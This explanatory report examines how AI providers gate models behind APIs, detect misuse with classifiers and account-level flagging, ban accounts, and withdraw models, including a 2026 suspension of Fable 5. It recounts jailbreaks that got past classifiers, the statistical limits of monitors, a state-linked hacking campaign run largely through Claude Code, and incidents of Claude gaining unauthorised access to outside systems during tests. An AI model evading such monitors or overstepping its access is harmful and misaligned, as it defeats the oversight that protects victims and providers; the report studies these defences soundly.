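# Controlled access to AI models: what provider monitoring and withdrawal achieve, and whom they exclude or expose

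## What it means to keep a model behind an API

Under controlled access, people can use an AI model but never receive a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement. The developers of most frontier models (the most capable at a given time) keep the weights on their own computers or a cloud company's, and let users send requests over the internet. A user's request, including any attached files and code, is called a prompt. Software sends prompts to the model through an application programming interface, or API. Apps such as ChatGPT and Claude add a chat window to much the same system.

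The provider is the company that runs the model and answers the requests. It is usually the developer, but sometimes a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). By contrast, anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a student types a question about a virus into a study app whose maker rents its model from a large developer. The app adds its own instructions, and perhaps the earlier conversation, then sends everything to the provider with a secret key that identifies the app maker's account. The provider's servers first use the key to check that the account is open and paid up, that it may use this model, and that it hasn't exceeded its rate limit, the cap on requests in a given period. If the provider has imposed a ban, meaning that it has closed the user's or organisation's account, the request is rejected before it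 reaches the model.

A classifier, a smaller automated system, then labels requests or answers as allowed or suspect. Biology is one field where Anthropic relies on classifiers, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that classifiers run on every request to the Fable models, the company's strongest general-release line, and cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, search results and files as well as the latest message. So text the student never typed can trigger a block.

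If the classifier flags the question, Anthropic's own apps normally pass it to a less capable model and label the answer accordingly. An outside app has to set up that fallback itself. Without it, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the app gets back a technically successful response that contains no answer, only a refusal code and usually a category such as "bio". The student's question may have been harmless. A harmless request or user that the system flags or blocks is a false positive, and Anthropic knowingly accepts some of these, since it describes the blocks as intentionally broad.

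If the question passes, the model starts writing, and a second check covers what it writes. This check can catch jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. A disguised question may get past the first check but produce an answer that looks plainly dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers can cut an answer off midway, in which case Anthropic tells developers to discard the fragment. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may instead delay the whole response to a user it suspects while it runs further checks, and if those fail, no text appears. A notice of an extra check does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation, according to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. Developers use several checks because any single one can fail, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls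 defence-in-depth.

The answer then goes back to the student, and the provider's log keeps some record of the exchange. The log shows at least which account made the request, how much text was involved and when, and it often includes the prompt and answer. Storing the prompt and answer after the request is finished is called data retention, and an agreement under which the provider does not store them is called zero data retention, or ZDR. The log lets a provider act on a pattern of requests as well as on a single message. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has sorted requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. A count of flagged requests would be enough to enforce this rule, but a provider probably needs the text to work out what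 a customer was trying to do.

### Who sits on the path

The student dealt with one app, but as many as four companies may have handled the question.

The app maker can read what its users type, often knows their names or email addresses, and can close their accounts. The model's developer sees a stream of requests from a single customer, so misuse by one user could lead it to cut off everyone on the app. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that app makers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for each end user, scrambled so that it reveals no personal information. OpenAI can then block one code without affecting the others. It cannot currently unblock an individual code, and it relies on the app maker to stop the blocked person from opening a new account.

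A reseller, which offers many developers' models through one API, may sit between the app maker and the developer. Vercel is one such reseller, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how it forwards the end user's identifier to whichever provider serves the request. Resellers can also inspect the traffic. OpenRouter records data such as length and response time for every request, classifies a small sample of prompts by subject, and screens all requests for child sexual abuse material, even those under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement.

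Amazon Bedrock, an AWS cloud service, rents out many developers' models. AWS copies each model into accounts that only AWS operates. Developers have no access to those accounts, so according to AWS's *Data protection*, they see neither the logs nor the customers' prompts and answers. AWS polices use itself, and its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* reserves the right to suspend a customer from one model or from the whole service. But developers can still set conditions. According to AWS's *Data retention*, most customers who want Anthropic's Fable 5 or its successors must let AWS keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and possibly have people review them, because Anthropic requires such review. AWS says it does not share this material with Anthropic. This arrangement for Fable 5 had changed within half a year. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference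 Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the prompts went to Anthropic itself, for 30 days, with human review.

The developer is the last party on the path. It can see the account, prompt, answer and history when the model is used on its own platform, but may see none of these when access is through a cloud company. Either way, it keeps powers that no one else on the path has, such as retraining the model or ending its supply everywhere. Withdrawal means making a model unavailable to users who had it, and a planned withdrawal is called a retirement.

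### What a download removes

With an open-weight model, the student could skip all of this. The student chooses which computer runs the model, the developer has no account to close, and there is no log unless the student keeps one. The file includes any safeguards the developer trained into the model, but the student can remove them by training the model a little further, which is called fine-tuning.

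Some control over the use of open-weight models may remain in practice. Large models need expensive hardware, so many users will rent the hardware or the running model from a company that can check accounts and filter prompts like any other provider. But users can switch to a less attentive host, and the developer can't prevent it.

A developer also cannot take back weights it has released. It can delete the file from its website, but not from the machines of people who already have it, and any of them can pass it on. The same is true of leaked weights. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. The controls a provider applies to API requests therefore depend on keeping the weights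 private.

### The options in between

Solaiman, a researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argued that "open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale with at least four levels of access between them. The examples below date from 2018 to 2022 and show how each model was first released, not its current availability.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer can still do |
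|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement, or a product with the model inside | DeepMind's Gopher | Everything |
| Staged release | One version after another, over months | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Delay or cancel the next stage |
| Hosted access | A web page or app | Midjourney | Watch, filter and cut off users |
| API access | A channel for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 | The same, with closer tracking and rate limits |
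| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B | Enforce a licence, with difficulty |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J | Enforce a licence, with difficulty |

Staged release fits awkwardly on this scale because it concerns timing, and a developer can stage its way towards any of the later levels. Who gets access is a separate choice, since a developer can open a hosted model, an API or even a download to everybody or only to people it has approved. A trusted-access programme gives vetted users a model, or abilities of a model, that the public does not get. Solaiman regards such restrictions as workable for hosted models, where the developer can revoke access, but unreliable for downloads, where one approved researcher can send the file to a colleague. Moving towards the open end makes outside audits and research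 easier but risks harder to control. Solaiman found that after GPT-2 in 2019 developers increasingly closed or limited their language models, most of all large companies with powerful models.

### Where the idea came from

In 2018, a group of researchers studying malicious uses of AI suggested "central access licensing" as a security measure. Companies already sold image recognition and sentiment analysis this way, letting customers use the capability through a central service while keeping the code private. Limits on speed could make mass-produced phishing emails uneconomical, and terms of use would give the provider legal recourse against abusers. The group also warned that the arrangement would exclude well-meaning researchers along with criminals, that a patient attacker might reconstruct the model from its answers, and that if a few organisations held all the services, they might misuse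 them.

OpenAI was the first to face the choice with a prominent language model. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. OpenAI later told the NTIA, a US government agency, that it had watched for misuse, seen nothing significant and published the full weights. A year later it withheld the weights of GPT-3, a far more capable model. OpenAI (2020) opened the API as a private test for approved customers. Before an app could go live, its maker had to explain who the end users were, how open-ended the app was and how it would deal with misuse. OpenAI promised to terminate access for uses such as harassment and spam. Academics were also studying misuse by customers. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) explored how providers of services such as facial recognition and translation could uncover it.

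*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the practice its usual name and made the fullest case for it. It defines structured access as constructing "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", by technical and often bureaucratic means. People can use the model under enforced conditions, but they do not get the weights.

Shevlane treats a model as both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which does work. Developers who worried about misuse had mostly asked how much of the information to publish. Shevlane thinks this question has no good answer, because no amount of information lets a user do only the beneficial things. For example, Microsoft published DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text, without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users who couldn't find a substitute for that code couldn't generate replies at all,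 while those who found one online could use the model without restriction. Offering the model as a tool through an API avoids this all-or-nothing outcome, because the provider can allow some uses and block others.

A developer that keeps its model behind an API needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the model, and others are part of the procedure around it. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients can turn away customers who plan to use it for diagnosis, without removing medicine from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building a copy that lacks the restrictions. Shevlane considers ways to enforce both sets of controls on the user's own hardware, such as encrypting the weights, and calls this "an uphill struggle" because the developer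 cannot see what happens there.

The Collingridge dilemma is that by the time anyone understands a technology's effects, it is too late to reverse them. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's shorter account for general readers, presents the ability to withdraw or narrow access as an answer to this dilemma. Shevlane responds to the objection that this centralises power by saying that governments or independent bodies could make the decisions about access.

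This argument is about what control makes possible, and its main example is GPT-3. It includes no measurement of how much misuse a provider catches. It is most persuasive where users cannot download a comparable model, which was easier to assume in 2022 than it is now.

### Benefits, costs and motives

Defenders of controlled access say its main benefits are that the provider can monitor use, ban people who abuse the model, repair a faulty safeguard for everyone at once, and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Controlled access also has three drawbacks. It gives a few companies, and the governments with power over them, control over a widely used technology. Users' prompts, which may contain medical details or trade secrets, pass through other people's computers. People who cannot pay or do not qualify are excluded.

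A company that cared only about money would also have good reason to keep its models behind an API. It cannot easily charge for a file that anyone may copy, but it can bill for every API request. When OpenAI was asked in 2020 why it had not published its models, it listed revenue to pay for its research, safety and policy work first, the difficulty and expense of running large models second, and the ability to respond to misuse third. The controls serve both commercial and safety purposes. A cap on requests, for example, hinders distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. This protects the developer's investment and helps keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

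A provider's stated reason therefore does not settle why access is closed. Cases where safety and commercial interest favor different decisions are more informative. Anthropic advises professional biologists and drug developers against using its Fable models for now because the classifiers block so much of their work, and turning away paying customers is hard to explain by revenue alone. The same classifiers also block some requests about building advanced language models. Anthropic's help page for users lists this as a safeguard alongside those for biology and hacking, while its developer documentation describes the category as help with "the development of competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict.

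## How providers detect misuse and ban accounts

A provider looks for misuse in stages. Classifiers check each request as it arrives, the provider later searches for patterns across many requests and accounts, and employees examine the cases that still look serious. The provider may then warn the customer, ban the account or report what it found to the authorities. It has to be more certain to ban an account than to block a single answer, because a mistaken ban can shut down a business that runs on the model.

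### What the classifiers block

Anthropic has explained its hacking classifiers in some detail. For Fable 5, it sorts requests about computer security into four categories. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
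| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying for a certificate | Allow, apart from mistakes |

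High-risk dual use is everyday work for penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weak points. A tester's requests can look just like a criminal's. They differ in who is asking and whether the system's owner agreed, which a classifier can't check from text alone. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole category until it has better ways to give access only to legitimate users.

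Anthropic's classifier also blocks many requests that it rates as probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the "safety margin". One can picture a classifier as scoring each request for how dangerous it looks, while the provider chooses the score at which blocking starts. If blocking started exactly where real danger starts, every harmful request that the classifier slightly underrated would get through. Anthropic sets the threshold lower, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. This stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

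Anthropic set a much larger margin for Fable 5 than for any of its earlier launches. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners because it finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, also attributed the caution to this shared ability. Anthropic accepted the extra false positives to make the model's other abilities widely available.

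A wide margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks move the boundary only a little, so the material they release comes from the margin and was probably harmless. Anthropic regards these jailbreaks as minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak releases one specific dangerous ability, and a universal jailbreak releases a whole class of them. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it thinks making any model fully resistant is probably impossible.

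The first public test of this reasoning came within days of the launch. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tried the same demonstration on older and weaker models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce it. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only borderline material. But after learning of the finding, the US government imposed the export controls that led to the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though that figure doesn't measure how well it blocks misuse in general. The new classifier also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often.

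Part of the problem was that companies and governments had no common way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a common scale with its partners. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily other people could find the technique. The total determines a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is level 0 regardless of its other scores.

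Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would probably rate 0 too. However, Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute and had an interest in how the finding was rated.

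The safety margin means that users' ordinary work sometimes stops or continues on a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average, according to early Anthropic data reported by Tech Jack Solutions. But Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported a switch to the older Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* recounts that this happened even when the only input was "hello".

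Fortune (2026) reported that, at launch, Fable 5 passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling the user, a practice Anthropic had disclosed deep in a 319-page safety document. Users could therefore mistake the weaker model's answer for the best Fable 5 could do. Anthropic made these switches visible after AI researchers complained. It can also change what it blocks after a model is released. In August 2026, it narrowed its biology classifier, which now blocks many fewer harmless requests.

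### Why one flag proves little

A provider cannot simply ban everyone whose request a classifier flags, as an invented example shows. Suppose users send 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Requests a day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 99,999,900 | about 500,000 |

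Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 95 divided by about 500,095, which is roughly 0.02%, or one correct flag in about 5,300. Precision is this low because of the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by a million to one, so even a small error rate on harmless requests produces far more false flags than there are harmful requests.

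Even cutting the false positives tenfold would raise precision only to about 0.2%. For half of all flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in a million. Having people review every flag is also impractical. At one minute each, half a million flags a day would occupy more than 1,000 full-time reviewers, who would find 95 harmful requests a day.

Low precision is easier to accept for blocking than for banning. In the example, the classifier stops 95 of the 100 harmful requests and lets 99.5% of the harmless ones through, which many providers would accept. If a wider safety margin caught 99% of harmful requests but wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, it would stop four more harmful requests a day but also block 1.5 million more harmless ones. A provider might accept that to prevent help with a biological weapon, but probably not to prevent a few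 phishing emails.

Anthropic ran a search of this kind in 2026, on its own testing and training records rather than its customers' conversations. It looked for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first checked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

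Running a filter that uses little compute, then a more thorough one, can make a very large search feasible, even when there is only one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. The earlier miss happened because the first search did not include the relevant transcripts, so a better classifier would not have prevented it.

### Adding up flags by account

Many kinds of misuse take more than one request, so a provider can learn more from weak flags by adding them up. Suppose that the provider in the invented example now investigates only accounts with at least five flags in 30 days. A harmless user who sends 100 requests in that time expects 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 flags. If the flags are independent, meaning that one flag makes another no more likely, the Poisson formula for rare events gives the chance of five or more:

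1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2 + 0.5³/6 + 0.5⁴/24) ≈ 0.00017

That is about 0.017%, or one harmless user in roughly 6,000. If 30 million such users together sent the 100 million requests a day, about 5,000 harmless accounts would reach the threshold each month. Reviewers could manage 5,000 accounts, but not the 15 million individual false flags that the same month would bring. Suppose also that the month's 3,000 harmful requests came from 300 accounts, ten from each. The rule would find nearly all 300, and about one in 18 of the accounts under investigation would belong to a real misuser.

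The result depends heavily on how the misuse is spread across accounts. If each of the 3,000 harmful requests came from a different account, hardly any of those accounts would reach five flags. Only the real-time classifier can stop somebody who needs a single dangerous answer. A fixed threshold also catches harmless heavy users. A harmless account that sends 2,000 requests receives ten flags on average and reaches five about 97% of the time, so the provider would have to consider the rate of flags as well as their number.

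The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. The causes of false positives tend to persist, because the user has the same job next week, works on the same code and keeps the same settings. At the invented rate of 0.5%, five independent false flags in a row would have a probability of one in 320 billion, yet Famulare reported blocks in session after session.

Security professionals face this problem constantly. Suppose that the classifier flags 5% of a penetration tester's legitimate requests. The tester can then expect five flags in 100 requests, and the chance of reaching the threshold is about 56% instead of 0.017%. If the classifier flags 20%, the tester is almost certain to reach the threshold, and that rate is plausible because Anthropic intends to block most of what penetration testers do. The accounts under investigation would then include many testers, and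 repeated flags would indicate a person's profession at least as much as bad intent.

A provider needs the stored requests to tell a security tester from an intruder, since both may trigger the same number of flags. A reviewer would want to know whose systems the customer was working on, and whether the customer had moved from finding weak points to copying other people's records. Stored requests also let a provider search past traffic when it learns of a new kind of attack, and link accounts that had seemed unrelated. Zero data retention prevents most of this. Providers are trying to reconcile it with monitoring, for instance by leaving the logs with the customer. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

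### From human review to a ban

Reviewers have to decide whether the activity is misuse, which accounts belong to the same people, and whom else to tell. At Anthropic, a Threat Intelligence team investigates the serious cases and shares its findings with the people who build the safeguards. The investigators need automated help with large cases and have used Claude to analyse the data.

A warning makes sense when the customer may have a good explanation or may not know what the users of its own app are doing. OpenAI's warning email and usual seven-day deadline give such a customer time to act, but they would also give a criminal time to finish. If the customer is clearly a criminal, the harder choice is probably whether to ban the first account at once or watch a little longer to find the group's other accounts, since the group will learn from a ban that the provider has noticed.

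A ban protects the provider's service but does nothing for people whose data a hacker has already taken. To help them, the provider has to contact them or the authorities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". In one case, involving suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, the company also worked with the victims.

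Anthropic has separately analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned others in that period, but included only the cases detailed enough to study the attackers' techniques thoroughly. Anthropic therefore banned more than two accounts a day for hacking on average, but the number of bans does not measure what share of the hackers it found.

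### An espionage campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weak points to exploiting them.

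The operators had posed as employees of legitimate security firms, and their individual tasks also looked legitimate. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, faster than any person could type. The case is therefore good evidence that pattern analysis can detect misuse that checks on single requests may miss.

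Anthropic does not say when the group started, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went unnoticed. The group had enough time to carry out a handful of break-ins, which Anthropic confirmed. The investigation then took another ten days, during which the company banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

The bans ended the group's use of Claude through those accounts and may have protected some of the remaining targets, but they could not recover stolen data. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had already given other teams its access to victims' networks. The group also kept its own software, which mainly coordinated freely available security tools and could presumably direct another model. Anthropic later improved its hacking classifiers and began work on earlier detection, which may have made later attacks harder.

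### Two influence operations in 2026

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had banned accounts behind two propaganda campaigns. A Russian group ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. An Iranian group pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict under the names of seven invented journalists. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) lists clues to the operators' origins, such as the languages of their prompts, but doesn't say what first drew OpenAI's attention to them.

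Both campaigns had run for months. The Iranian group's articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, though the group may not have used ChatGPT throughout. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian campaign's operators claimed to have used a fake official email address in May 2026, five months before the announcement.

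The Russian operators had mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), so the ban on their accounts mostly ended help with internal reporting. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to make campaign material. Much of the centre's published work came from employees in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. But the operators also used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranian group lost help with editing articles, pitching them to editors and writing social media comments. Few people had reacted to the comments, but OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost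 2 million Facebook followers.

OpenAI said that the campaigns resembled complex operations from before AI and "used AI to make some of the workflows easier". The bans therefore probably did the campaigns less damage than the publicity did. The Russians had drafted internal reports in ChatGPT, and these let OpenAI see parts of their campaign that involved no AI. OpenAI investigated the claims in the reports, shared information with the authorities and published its findings. It rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted to reach that level.

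### New accounts and other people's accounts

A banned user may return with another account. OpenAI exposed a Russian influence operation called "Stop News" in October 2024. A year later, in *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), it reported banning a new set of accounts from the same operation. The group had also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI noted that malicious users increasingly appeared to combine several models. When they do, each provider sees only part of the activity, and a ban by one provider may do little more than make them switch to another.

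Criminals also use other people's accounts by stealing their API keys, which they use themselves or sell, often through fraudulent resellers. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described one stolen key that attackers used for about three weeks, and a politically motivated hacker who ran a whole campaign on stolen keys for a month. Attackers work much faster than that, and in one of the ShinyHunters cases they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

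When someone uses a stolen key, the provider at first attributes the activity to the key's owner, who also gets the bill. Banning the account would cut off the victim, so it would be fairer to cancel the key and warn the owner. To do that, the provider first has to notice that two different people are using the account. People who buy access from fraudulent resellers can also become victims. One reseller offered cheap access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model and stole the buyers' Anthropic credentials.

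Account controls did work in one case that Anthropic describes. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group stole keys belonging to Anthropic's customers, but every attempt to reach the model failed.

### Misuse that nobody noticed

Threat reports describe misuse that a provider found and chose to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has identified. Nobody can calculate from these reports what share of misuse providers catch, because the number of missed cases is unknown. A rise in bans could come from more misuse, better detection or both.

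Checking a random sample of unflagged traffic would not reveal much either. In the invented example, the classifier misses five harmful requests a day among the roughly 99.5 million requests it does not flag. A team that read 100,000 of these would have about a one-in-200 chance of finding even one harmful one. Testers can instead send their own harmful requests and count how many get through, but this measures performance only against the attacks they thought of. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Fable 5 safeguards in this general way and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

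Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the September 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos models. This could mean that the stricter safeguards work. But Fable 5 had been on general release for only about two months of the period, hackers may have preferred models with fewer blocks, and Anthropic may have missed misuse of the Fable and Mythos models.

Providers sometimes discover that a safeguard has not been working as they thought. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The company raised its past rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. A low count of flags from those eleven months could have reflected the gap rather than a lack of misuse.

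In October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of a related kind of monitoring at Anthropic. This monitoring, described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is meant to address misalignment, the danger that models themselves might act against people's intentions. It mainly covers the company's own internal use of its models. The review did not assess how well Anthropic catches customers who misuse Claude, but some of the difficulties are the same because both tasks involve searching huge numbers of transcripts for rare events.

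Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version included examples withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

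## Withdrawing or changing a model already in use

Banning accounts works when the problem is a particular customer. If the model behaves badly, or if a jailbreak works for anyone who learns it, the provider has to change the service for everyone. The change can range from adding a classifier to permanently withdrawing the model.

### How fast and how complete each action is

Providers have four main options. They can add a classifier without changing the model, or replace the current version with an earlier one (a rollback). They can also suspend the model, so that nobody can use it until they restore it, or retire it permanently, normally after giving notice.

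| Action | Example | Time it took | What stops | What users keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Fable 5, June 2026 | At most 18 days | One jailbreak technique, in over 99% of cases | The rest of the model, with more false positives |
| Rollback | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | About 24 hours | The faults of the latest version | The previous version |
| Suspension | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Under five hours from the government's order | All use | The provider's other models |
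| Retirement | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2026 | 15 days' notice, with seven more weeks for some business uses | All use in that product | A newer model |

The classifier took at most eighteen days to prepare. It may have been ready sooner, because Anthropic was also negotiating with the government during that time and has not said when the classifier was ready.

Suspending a model takes little technical work. The provider's servers already check whether each account may use the requested model, so the provider only has to deny access to every account. But cloud companies run their own copies, so they have to suspend the model too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommends checking whether any supplier might still be sending requests to the suspended models.

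A rollback removes only faults that the newer version introduced, so it does not stop a jailbreak that also works on the previous version. A provider can also act quickly by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that it places before every conversation. OpenAI did this as a stopgap hours before its April 2025 rollback. Editing the prompt is a reasonable way to soften a model's tone but a poor defence against jailbreaks, which largely work by getting the model to ignore its instructions.

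### What withdrawal cannot reach

Withdrawing a model stops it from giving new answers, but people keep the answers they already have, and any code it wrote for them keeps running. Fable 5 was on general release for a little over three days before it was suspended, and anyone who used it to find a software flaw in that time still knew about the flaw afterwards.

A provider also cannot withdraw distilled copies of its model, because they run without the provider, and its classifiers and bans do not apply to them. These copies are usually partial, since they pick up only the abilities demonstrated in the original model's saved answers. Withdrawing the original would prevent a copier from collecting more answers, which helps only if the copier still needs them.

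If a provider suspends a model and later restores it unchanged, jailbreaks that worked before will work again. A temporary suspension therefore gives the provider time, and its value depends on how the provider uses that time and on what attackers can use instead, including models they can download.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

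Some officials had already lost trust in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

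On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Jassy also said that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models were a concern. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

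The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that a call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

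Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing the models to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. It covered foreigners inside the United States because giving them access to controlled technology counts as exporting it, known as a "deemed export". American citizens at home could have kept their access. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A billing address may show where a customer lives, but not the customer's citizenship. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for all users and left its other models running.

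A provider that knew its users' nationalities could have cut off far fewer of them. But it would first have had to collect identity documents from a very large number of people, almost all of whom had done nothing wrong.

### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials also said the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. They didn't consider other companies' models a comparable threat because none had reached Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

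Semafor also reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. As Nolan notes, it was unclear what evidence officials had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access in its talks with the company.

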